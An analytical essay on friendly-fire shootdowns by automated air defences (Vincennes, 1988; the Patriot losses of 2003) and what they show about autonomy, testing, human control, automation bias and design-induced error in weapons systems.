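Nobody meant to kill the 293 people who died in the three shootdowns, but the shootdowns may have been foreseeable. The Defense Science Board found that exercises had exposed the weakness in IFF many times before the Iraq war. Scharre reports that Patriot batteries had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and considers both the IFF failure and the crew's excessive trust preventable. The Tornado case is therefore better evidence that armed forces deploy weapons with known flaws than that the weapons are unpredictable. Campaigners may find that just as worrying, but better management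 could in principle fix it.

The F/A-18 loss is a better example of surprise, at least if Scharre is right that a false track triggered the launch. The Vincennes only partly fits Perrow's theory. Its IFF query window stayed near the airfield while the airliner flew on, which is the kind of hidden interaction Perrow described. But the system was not very tightly coupled, since the captain let his first deadline for firing pass and the correct altitude was available on a console.

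In none of these cases did a weapon select and engage a target with no human role. One reply to this objection, in *Losing Humanity*, is that existing defences already raise concerns about civilians "that full autonomy would only magnify". Air defence is a fairly favourable setting for automation because crews are trained and the range of targets is limited, so one might expect weapons that roam more freely to do worse. The reply works for errors that originate in the machine, such as Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado, but is weak for the Vincennes, where people reported a descending fighter although the equipment had recorded the airliner climbing.

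### Autonomy and complexity

Scharre distinguishes a machine's autonomy from its complexity, and the claim that more autonomy makes a weapon harder to predict confuses the two. A landmine needs no human once someone has laid it, yet its mechanism is very simple, while an airliner can be hard to understand even with pilots at the controls. In 2009, frozen speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots then misread what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died.

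Autonomous weapons are often more complex, because a weapon that cannot consult a person has to handle more situations itself. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car, whose owner cannot list every stop and turn in advance. But Scharre rejects "unpredictable" as a general description of complex autonomous systems, because they may behave as expected in most conditions. Operators do become less sure where those conditions end, and so cannot avoid using the system outside them. Machine learning adds to this uncertainty, since even a trained system's developers may not be able to explain what it has learned.

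A weapon can also behave as expected and still hit something its user would have spared. *Losing Humanity* reports Sharkey's criticism that a Harpy cannot tell an air-defence radar from a radar that an enemy has placed on a school. The uncertainty here is about the target's surroundings, and more reliable software would not remove it. Limits on the area and duration of the weapon's search would reduce it.

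Sharkey's best evidence for unpredictability is a 2011 case in which two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that reacted to each other. Within a week, the price of an out-of-print book rose from about $50 to more than $23 million. Both programs were simple and predictable, but neither seller knew the other's rule. Opposing armies will keep their algorithms secret, so nobody will be able to test how their weapons interact. Scharre makes a similar point about the US stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when a leading share index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Both cases are only analogies, but unlike the shootdowns, they involve competing machines.

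### Damage potential and common-mode failure

Scharre compares the risks of different weapons by their damage potential, the harm that a failing system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is, including the weapon's explosive power and surroundings, and on the time between failure and correction. The weapon's speed, range and ammunition supply also matter. As a simplification, a weapon that attacks *r* targets a minute and takes *t* minutes to stop can make at most *r* × *t* wrongful attacks, or fewer if it runs out of ammunition. At two attacks a minute, a weapon could make one wrongful attack if stopped after 30 seconds, or 120 if stopped after an hour.

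Scharre illustrates the idea with four anti-radar weapons, two real and two imagined. All four could use the same sensor and software, so the same fault could make any of them mistake a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar.

| Weapon | What people decide | What the fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | To fire at a known or likely radar | One missile may hit a wrong target nearby; the crew can stop firing more |
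| Harpy | To search a wide area | Each Harpy may hit one wrong target; those in the air may be impossible to recall |
| Drone that asks for approval (imagined) | To approve each target the drone finds | One missile may go astray; the controller can refuse further attacks |
| Fully autonomous drone (imagined) | To send the drone on patrol | The drone may attack wrong targets until it has no missiles left |

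Damage potential measures how much harm a failure could cause, regardless of how likely it is. An autonomous weapon could make fewer mistakes than a crew and still be capable of causing a much larger disaster, so a good average safety record would not answer Scharre's concern.

The concern grows when many copies of a weapon are in use. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent systems fail together. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had backup generators in case it lost grid power and flood walls in case of high waves. In 2011 an earthquake cut the grid power and caused a tsunami that went over the walls and disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. Weapons with identical software have a similar weakness, because a flaw or successful hack that affects one is likely to affect them all. Human errors vary more, and Scharre considers it extremely unlikely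 that thousands of people would make exactly the same mistake.

According to US Central Command, two Patriot batteries both mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, which is a small example of how errors in identical systems may not be independent. But people's errors are not fully independent either. Scharre cites an Army investigation that criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot community, so other crews might well have made the same mistake as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Variety among human operators seems to protect well against thousands of simultaneous errors, but less well against the same error recurring in crews with the same training.

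The shootdowns only partly support the claim that autonomy removes a useful safeguard. People were involved in all three cases, and the missiles still launched. Scharre argues that people can prevent the second mistake. After the Tornado loss, Patriot units went into standby to prevent automatic launches, but within two weeks an order to get ready led to the F/A-18 shootdown. There was no third Patriot shootdown. UNIDIR is more doubtful about human supervisors because they may not understand what a system is doing in time to correct it. This weakens the case for simply adding an operator. It also slightly weakens the argument for a ban, since removing a supervisor who could not have intervened reduces safety very little.

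### The limits of testing

The claim about testing is the easiest to defend. Scharre cites estimates that software typically contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing can reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless. NASA got the space shuttle's code down to zero known errors, but the code had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took teams of engineers a great deal of labour. Testing also has to cover combinations of conditions, and the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist concluded in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all.

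Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a single failure, under the conditions of real use. Testers also cannot fully reproduce an enemy who is looking for weaknesses that the tests missed. Expert judgment is a poor substitute for testing. After the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and that engineers were far more pessimistic than managers.

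All this is true of any complex weapon, including those that wait for human approval. Autonomy changes how much harm an undetected fault can do before someone notices. Testing also worked better in the Patriot case than the argument suggests. Exercises had revealed the IFF problem, but the Army had not fixed it.

### From risk to prohibition

Normal accident theory applies equally to nuclear power and aviation, which governments have generally regulated rather than banned. Scharre writes that nuclear power became much safer after Three Mile Island, largely because the industry learned from it. A defender of autonomous weapons could accept all the factual claims above and ask for certification, better training and accident investigations.

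Campaigners reply that everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas an enemy will try to make a weapon fail. Sharkey points out that jamming could cut the link an operator needs to call off an attack. Campaigners also argue that war has no outside regulator to impose a pause on two armies, whereas US stock exchanges now halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. The exchanges did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

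In 2007 a US bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear weapons from one base to another, and the weapons sat unsecured until the next day. Scharre argues that armed forces that make such mistakes with nuclear weapons may be even less careful with autonomous weapons, because they will see those as less dangerous.

These differences justify stricter rules than those for airliners, but they do not show that every autonomous weapon should be illegal. Perrow weighed a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of doing without it, and concluded that society should abandon some technologies. UNIDIR lists a prohibition or moratorium as one option, alongside technical standards and verification. Under a prohibition, UNIDIR would place the burden of proving safety on those who want to introduce the weapons.

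Scharre's answer to Perrow's test varies by weapon. At least 30 countries have defences with supervised automatic modes, because a volley of missiles could overwhelm a human operator. Scharre considers these defences clearly valuable. The case for fully autonomous attack weapons is weaker, since short-range, jam-resistant radio could often let a person in a nearby vehicle stay in control. Scharre finds the military value of autonomous weapons that target people "questionable, at best", because soldiers on foot move slowly enough for a human to approve attacks in time.

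That is close to what Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want, which helps explain why Stop Killer Robots hosts a paper that does not call for a ban. Its author, Scharre, played a leading role in setting Pentagon policy on autonomous systems between 2008 and 2013, according to a biographical note in Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). The campaign can use his account of the risks and add its own legal and moral objections to machines that kill, which would hold even if the machines never malfunctioned.

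Scharre and Human Rights Watch differ more over weapons that lose contact with their operators. Scharre thinks it might be reasonable to let an uncrewed vehicle cut off from its operators use limited force to defend itself, and would leave armed forces to weigh the risk. The treaty Human Rights Watch proposes would allow such a vehicle only if preset limits on its targets, area and time amounted to meaningful human control.

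## What the incidents show about keeping a human in control

Most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons rely on some form of human control, but people took part in all three shootdowns and did not prevent them. A useful rule therefore has to specify what the people in control must know and be able to do.

### Two standards for human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and left it loosely defined to give governments something to negotiate over. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study by the researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, the phrase's supporters broadly mean that, at a minimum, no machine should use force without any human control. They also hold that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not in control.

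Supporters propose technical limits on the weapon, limits on where and for how long it operates, and requirements that its users understand how it works and be able to switch it off. Most want all three without ranking them, but Bode and Watts consider the requirements on users decisive.

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. A commander may exercise that judgment by choosing the weapon's mode hours before it fires.

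For meaningful control, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed to know that the software's criteria for classifying something as a missile were broad, and to have an independent way of checking the classification. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to get ready before the F/A-18 was shot down would have needed to know that the order would cause them to fire.

Under the American standard, a commander could reasonably have chosen automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to carry out each step manually. That choice would have been harder to defend with so many friendly aircraft nearby. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites Defense Science Board figures of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war.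 As a hypothetical example, if Patriot had recognised all nine missiles but also mislabelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missile labels, and nearly a third of all its missile labels would have been wrong.

Patriot crews were already working under a rule requiring human control in 2003. According to Bode and Watts, US law has since 1987 barred ballistic missile defences from using lethal force without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but nobody has defined an affirmative decision. Hawley writes that officials consider the military's requirement for "positive human control" met even when there is little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

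### Why Patriot was so hard to supervise

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve Patriot operators' vigilance after the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley explains that an operator has to authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode Patriot fires unless someone stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in much more crowded airspace, where mistakes were more likely, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

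Early studies found this mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Hawley thinks the Army came home complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automated air defence. He recalls that after the 2003 losses, a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

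Hawley became involved again in 2004, when an Army general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People supervising a machine that usually works have little to do, so their attention fades. A long run of successes also encourages them to skip checks, and they lose practice at the task the machine has taken over. When something goes wrong, they have very little time to notice it, work out what the machine is doing and intervene. Making the machine more reliable may not help, because supervisors get even less practice when failures are rarer.

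Automation called for more training, but after 1991 the Army provided less and used less experienced crews. Bode and Watts cite an account that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews practised mainly to pass the certification they needed to join the duty roster.

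Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Patriot crews trusted the system without question partly because the Army had taught them to. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concluded that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in the bias.

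The F/A-18 loss shows how an extra human step can fail. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had put launchers on standby, apparently so they could check again before firing. Hawley says the tactical director at battalion headquarters meant only to prepare when ordering the launchers to "ready", and either did not know or forgot under pressure that the first available launcher would then fire.

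Hawley also explains how a missile could hit a jet that nobody had targeted, which Scharre leaves unexplained. In his account, radar interference created a false missile track, and the interceptor's own seeker detected the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile. The Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, since the crew had done what it was trained to do.

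The Air Force then withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units launched no more missiles during the invasion. The lack of a third shootdown is so weak evidence that crews had learned from the first two. By 2017 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching crews to question its classifications, but it had not made training much longer. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in operational tests.

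He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". Even so, he does not oppose automatic defences against large missile attacks. He wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to trust the system, and developers to test designs with users early enough to change them.

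### Whether human control is already nominal

Bode and Watts argue that Patriot's problems are typical of modern air defence. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated, from short-range guns to ballistic missile defences, and recorded what each could do automatically. Where they could find figures, they also noted response times and how many targets each system could handle at once. In automatic mode, several short-range systems reportedly engage a target around six seconds after detecting it. The Russian S-400, a longer-range system, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

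At such speeds, a requirement for human approval may give operators only a brief chance to veto. Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some situations, in two senses: operators cannot properly deliberate, and each upgrade has left them less to do. They also think states have come to accept this reduced role without openly debating it. They support the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots but disagree with its 2020 judgment that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to be under meaningful human control.

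Their case studies include the three shootdowns and two later airliner losses. In 2014 a Buk missile launcher in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. The launcher was working without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it, so its crew probably did not know what they were shooting at. In 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said the operator had received warnings of cruise missiles, could not reach superiors and had about ten seconds to decide.

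The evidence that human control is meaningless is strong for Patriot in 2003 and for any defence that must respond within seconds, but weaker for air defence as a whole. The catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' publicity, and describes what systems can do. It cannot show how often crews use automatic modes or overrule them, and the case studies cover only failures. The two later cases are also better evidence of problems with poorly informed people than with automation. It is unknown how much control the Buk crew had, and Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode, since its software would not have mistaken an airliner for a cruise missile.

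### Making control real at the moment of firing

One response to the incidents is to give operators what they lacked. Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how a weapon chooses targets and where it is known to fail, have an adequate picture of the situation, and be able to question the weapon's output and stop an attack. They also argue that states should not develop weapons that make these conditions impossible. Read strictly, these requirements would seem to rule out automatic modes against very fast missiles, where Hawley thinks automation is most necessary.

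These conditions address gaps in the Patriot cases. The Army knew that Patriot's classifications were unreliable, but according to Bode and Watts, it kept promising a technical fix when it should have told operators about the problem. They acknowledge that more training alone would not be enough, because a well-trained person can still lose track of events while watching a machine do the work.

ARI concentrates on time, proposing a minimum of five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. The proposal draws partly on a laboratory study of automated driving. According to ARI's summary of the research, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven.

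The five-second rule would have done little to protect the Tornado. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds and cites Hawley, but his paper doesn't contain that figure, and the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute. In either case, the crew could have waited five seconds and still had no good reason to doubt the system's label. A pause might have helped in the F/A-18 case if the display had warned the tactical director that a launch was imminent. ARI says time is necessary but not sufficient, and also wants better training and displays that show the basis for a machine's recommendation.

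### Lewis's case for earlier control

Larry Lewis draws the opposite conclusion in his CNA paper. He thinks participants in the UN talks have put too much faith in having a person make the final decision to fire, since soldiers who make that decision often misidentify civilians and friendly forces. He wants governments to focus on preventing unintended engagements by any effective means, including decisions made long before anyone fires.

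Lewis's main example is the F/A-18 shootdown. He lists five places where people could have changed the outcome, besides the order that put the launchers into operation and the launch itself, which are the only decisions that matter in a narrow view of control. How much intervening at each would have helped depends partly on whether Patriot misclassified the jet, as Lewis believes, or displayed a false track, as Hawley and Scharre believe.

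| Where people could have intervened | If Patriot misclassified the jet | If the track was false |
|---|---|---|
| Placing batteries in the Karbala Gap | Another position might have kept the jet out of range | The same |
| Setting up return corridors for aircraft | A track inside a corridor would have looked friendly | A corridor might have kept the jet away from the interceptor |
| Sharing the E-3 early-warning aircraft's data | Its friendly label could have reached the crew | The crew might have seen a friendly jet nearby, but not what the track was |
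| Teaching operators to compare tracks with other data | They could have matched the track to the jet | They might have noticed that other sensors saw no missile |
| Telling higher command about the engagement | Someone with a wider view might have objected | The same |

The first two are planning decisions and would have required nothing of the crew in the last minute. The other three work only if somebody uses the information before the missile launches. Higher command may not catch the error either, because US Central Command found that a command centre had also marked the jet as a missile. Lewis's own example therefore supports adding earlier control to a final check, but gives much less reason to drop the check.

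The same is true of his evidence from Afghanistan. From 2009, international forces spent more time learning what normal civilian activity looked like, and planned where to put troops and snipers so that they would need heavy weapons less. Lewis reports that the civilian casualties these forces caused fell over time, with no apparent harm to their missions. These changes left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure, but they still decided whether to fire.

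Bode and Watts object that existing limits on where and against what air defences can be used have not prevented disasters. Lewis could reply that the limits in 2003 were badly chosen. The Air Force's withdrawal of firing authority prevented further mistakes, but it left Patriot almost useless against ballistic missiles because there was often no time to ask permission. Hawley writes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

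The two positions overlap because decisions made before a battle about training, data links and rules for using automatic modes largely determine whether an operator can exercise real control during it. The remaining disagreement is over the law. Bode and Watts want a treaty to guarantee control over specific targeting decisions, while Lewis fears that this focus will distract governments from measures that might save more lives.

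### The Vincennes as a test

The Vincennes shootdown is difficult for both sides of the debate. The captain considered one particular aircraft, held fire at his first deadline and then authorised the attack himself. That is close to the highest level on the scale of human control that Bode and Watts use, yet this was by far the deadliest of the three shootdowns. A rule that required only a human decision would not have prevented it.

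A general warning against trusting machines would not have been a complete remedy either. Some analysts call the case one of "under-trust", because the crew disregarded accurate information from Aegis. The air-warfare adviser needed to believe the altitude on his console rather than what his colleagues were telling him. But the crew also trusted a machine too much when the identification supervisor accepted a military IFF code that probably came from another aircraft. People on the same ship made these opposite mistakes within minutes, so telling them to trust machines more would not have fully solved the problem.

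Bode and Watts blame the complexity of the interaction between people and machines. *Machine Failing* (2024) also uses the Vincennes as a case study in how flaws in developing and buying military software contribute to accidents. Understanding the situation is the most relevant here of the three conditions Bode and Watts propose. The third condition would have to be broader, because the crew needed to question one another as well as the equipment.

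Lewis's approach explains more of the background. After Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the US frigate Stark in 1987, the United States gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire first. The Vincennes was also fighting close to an airfield, so it lost much of the extra warning time that its long-range radar should have provided. Different rules or a different position might have saved the airliner. Even so, the easiest remaining safeguard was to check the altitude just before firing, and the captain of the nearby frigate Sides correctly judged the aircraft harmless at about the same time. Both facts are reasons not to give up on human judgment at the end of the process.

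### Recent work on human oversight

Researchers now study both kinds of mistake together. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, in which people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested cadets at the US Military Academy for both. Cadets resemble a Patriot crew more closely than the general public does, but an experiment cannot reproduce weeks of uneventful shifts or the fear of an incoming missile.

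Much of this newer work concerns decision-support systems, which recommend targets or courses of action and leave the decision to a person. They are useful because they save mental effort, but Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that this also encourages people to hand over judgments they should make themselves. Adding a human approval step would not be enough to solve this problem, because the approver may depend on the system for most of what they know about the target.

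The United States has used such a system, Maven, in its 2026 war against Iran. ARI cites reports that Maven enabled strikes at a pace people could not have sustained without it, and writes that targeting mistakes have occurred in the same operations. ARI adds that it remains unclear whether the analysts can assess the system's recommendations and intervene. It wants Congress to require suppliers to show, before they win a contract, that people can oversee their systems, because much of what an operator can see and question is fixed by the time a system enters service.

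## Design-induced error as an alternative to blaming people or machines

News coverage of the shootdowns often blamed either the crew or the equipment. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that overwrought sailors on the Vincennes had misread accurate radar data. For the Patriot shootdowns, an Army briefing that Government Executive described in 2003 pointed to operators who had trained for ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at following aircraft. SpaceNews, summarising the Defense Science Board's review, instead reported that Patriot had too much autonomy. Human-factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, also consider the possibility that the operators were competent and the equipment worked as intended, but its design made the mistake likely.

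### How design can cause a mistake

A design-induced error is a mistake by an operator that the equipment, display or procedure made likely. For example, many kitchen stoves have four burners in a square and four knobs in a row, and cooks often turn the wrong knob because the layout does not show which knob controls which burner. By contrast, if a burner keeps heating after the cook turns it off, the stove has malfunctioned. A cook who turns the right knob and then forgets the pan has made an ordinary operator error. A cook who relies on an automatic timer and never checks whether the food is done shows automation bias.

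These causes call for different remedies. A warning to be careful may help one cook for a while, but the next cook will turn the wrong knob too. Arranging the stove's knobs in the same pattern as its burners would prevent most of these mistakes. Specialists apply the same reasoning to accidents by asking whether another person with equal training would probably have made the same mistake. If so, the cause lies in the equipment, and punishing the operator will do little to prevent the next accident.

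A single accident involves only one crew, so investigators need evidence from other sources, such as exercises, near misses or complaints, to show that the mistake recurs. Military crews share training as well as equipment, so a mistake that many crews make could come from either. To find out which, someone has to change one and keep the other the same.

### Altitude, IFF and track numbers on the Vincennes

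The Vincennes crew shared information through four large screens. According to the Fogarty report, these showed an aircraft's position, course, speed and label but could not show its altitude in real time. The crew had to read the altitude as a number on an individual console. Aegis also had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators in the middle of a gunfight had to compare altitude readings from different moments.

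Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large screens. Admiral Crowe suggested also showing "ascending" or "descending" there, and wanted further work on how Aegis presented urgent information. He also wrote that Aegis had performed as designed. This is consistent with his suggestions, because a system can meet its specification and still be poorly designed for its users.

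The information missing from the large screens probably did more to hide the altitude error than to cause it. The petty officer who reported a descent had a console that showed the altitude rising, and General Crist concluded that the petty officer could not have been reading from it. The air-warfare adviser also had the correct altitude in front of him. But if the large screens had shown a climb, the captain and everyone around him could have noticed that the reports were wrong.

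The identification error is a better example of design-induced error. The supervisor had selected the airliner, but the IFF indicator kept querying the area around the airfield. An operator who selects an aircraft would expect any reply to come from it. Fogarty recommended looking for a way to make the query window follow the selected aircraft. He also asked for a review of operator training, so he evidently thought better-prepared operators could avoid this mistake. One crew member recalled querying the airliner again and receiving only Mode III, an IFF mode that both civil and military aircraft use, so the reply neither supported the F-14 label nor ruled it out.

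The role of track numbers, the labels that Aegis gives to the objects it follows, is more disputed. The Vincennes had first reported the airliner as 4474, while the frigate Sides used 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks and kept 4131. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Captain Rogers then asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. The report was accurate, but 4474 now belonged to a US Navy jet. Kristen Ann Dotterway, who reconstructed this sequence in a 1992 master's thesis, criticised Aegis for changing the number without alerting its operators.

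Fogarty's finding that no other aircraft shared the number 4131 does not rebut Dotterway's explanation, which depends on a second aircraft receiving the old number, 4474. The timing is a bigger problem. An operator called up 4474 at 06:52, and the number left the system 40 seconds later. Crowe placed the petty officer's first report of a descent after 06:53:45, when 4474 was no longer available to look up. Other operators remembered an earlier descent, so the mix-up may have first suggested that the aircraft was descending. The mix-up is a plausible explanation for the mistaken speed of 445 knots but a weaker one for the repeated reports of falling altitude.

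### Patriot's classifications and modes

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traced the 2003 shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The Army had asked about operators' vigilance, but Hawley's team began its explanation with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate tasks without considering the effect on people. Patriot's operators had to do the tasks the system could not, and its designers had paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether anyone could perform them.

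One of these tasks was to catch wrong classifications. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate but never tested whether they could.

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had little chance of recognising the error. Patriot's broad criteria for classifying missiles produced a definite missile symbol, and the crew had no other source that contradicted it. Hawley writes that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, which may be the source of ARI's figure. Even with the minute that the British inquiry estimated, another crew with the same equipment and training would probably have fired. That makes the equipment a likely cause, but it does not rule out the training, which the UK Ministry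 of Defence said had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The F/A-18 loss points to a problem with Patriot's operating modes. In Hawley's later account, the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning to prepare them, and one fired. An order that sounds like preparation but can launch a missile invites mistakes, especially if its effect depends on a setting chosen earlier. The Defense Science Board supports this reading only indirectly. Its members thought Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures were poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq, but they did not call the modes unclear in their public summary. The evidence of confusion therefore comes mainly from Hawley's account.

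Exercises had already revealed a weakness in IFF. A failed IFF reply is an equipment fault and does not by itself cause an operator to misread anything. But Patriot's designers chose to have its software count a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the known weakness in IFF made a wrong classification by Patriot more likely.

After the war the Army revised Patriot's software to correct many of these problems and tested it with another unit. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Different people repeating the same mistake would normally suggest that the equipment was at fault, but this unit had also trained poorly, as Hawley's team had warned before the test. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared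 them for. The Army could have responded by simplifying the system or by raising the standard, so the result does not show that design alone was at fault.

### Jeffrey Ding's theory of software development

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that armed forces keep acquiring systems with such faults because of the way they develop software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials and contractors settle the requirements first. Contractors then design and write the program, and the people who will operate it have little say until the final tests, when major changes are difficult and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions relevant to safety came at the concept stage.

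In his theory, late feedback leads to accidents in three ways: displays confuse their users, developers overlook hazards that users could have told them about, and known hazards remain because it is too late to redesign the system. One overlooked hazard emerged in the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the battery's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

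Ding's evidence on the Vincennes includes an interview with Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s for its main contractor, RCA. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier systems and argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers objected that display space was limited, that operators might get too much information, that the radar's wide beam could make the readings unreliable, and that the Navy had not asked for the indicator. Jaffe recalled that Navy representatives reviewed the requirements and then came to a single meeting of a few hours. He thought the officers RCA heard from lacked experience operating such systems, so RCA did not get the operators' perspective from the Navy.

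Ding tests his theory against two older ones, normal accident theory and high reliability theory. According to high reliability theory, one way to stay safe is to let experienced operators depart from procedure when something goes wrong. Ding argues that scholars who apply either theory to military software usually begin their analysis after the system has entered service, and so miss the contractors and procurement officials who shaped it.

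He chose three accidents that seemed to suit the older theories, so that they would not be easy tests of his own. In each, he looked for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known flaw that came from the development process, that did not add complexity and that training could not have fixed. He also checked whether development decisions had produced the complexity or the operator problems central to the other theories. He contrasts these accidents with a fourth case, in which the software performed well.

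| Case | What normal accident theory explains | What high reliability theory explains | What Ding adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Aegis was complex, and the change of track number may have surprised its users | The crew had little experience of using Aegis under stress | RCA had rejected the climb indicator, and Aegis gave no alert when a track number changed |
| Patriot, 2003 | Radars working close together produced false missile tracks | Crews were inexperienced and relied too much on automation | Tests and exercises had already exposed the classification and IFF problems |
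| Collision of the US destroyer John S. McCain with an oil tanker, 2017; ten sailors died | The steering system was needlessly complex, and the waters were crowded | The crew was tired and had too little training on the system | The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the controls |
| Evacuation of Kabul, 2021 | The theory would lead one to expect failures in such a complex, hurried operation | A 17-day operation left no time for long-term learning | Air Force developers repaired the flight-planning software within 12 hours, with help from its users |

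The McCain collision is the clearest case of design-induced error among the four. Crew in different parts of the ship could take over the steering, and they became confused about which station controlled each propeller. The touch screens also gave less physical feedback than mechanical throttles. Operators told investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident, and crews across the surface fleet later said they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The problem therefore extended beyond the people on duty that day. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the design had made the crew's errors more likely.

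The same collision fits poorly with high reliability theory, according to which operators' freedom to depart from normal procedure is a source of safety. The captain had got used to running the steering system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automated functions. That mode removed built-in safeguards, so his freedom to use it made an accident more likely.

Ding concludes that development and procurement decisions were central to all three accidents. He still accepts a role for the older theories. He agrees that normal accident theory fits the false track in the F/A-18 case, and argues that poor development can itself produce complex systems and leave operators unable to run them reliably. He doubts that experience alone would have let the Patriot crews prevent their accidents, because they had little time to overrule the software and little information on which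 to base that decision.

Ding's cases are good evidence that early decisions contributed to these accidents, but they cannot show that waterfall development makes accidents more frequent. He describes the method as typical of military software, so it must also have produced many systems without comparable disasters. He does not compare those systems with the failures. All four cases are American, and the only success is planning software used in a single airlift. Ding acknowledges that this success does not prove safety over years of use and that a failure of the planning software would have had different consequences.

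Ding also goes beyond the evidence on IFF. He writes that the Defense Science Board found fault with technology from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, but the Board's public summary criticised the performance of the whole Mode 4 system. The British inquiry found that Patriot's Mode 4 equipment was working and that the Tornado's IFF had failed. Better communication between Raytheon and Patriot crews might have improved the missile criteria, but it would not have fixed the Tornado's IFF.

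### Blame, hindsight and the case for a ban

A design-based explanation can excuse commanders. When Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci released the Vincennes findings, he promised changes to the Aegis displays but disciplined no one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A focus on displays can also leave out how the ship came to be fighting near an airfield. Some critics argue that Rogers's aggressive pursuit of Iranian gunboats helped create the time pressure under which his crew made its mistakes.

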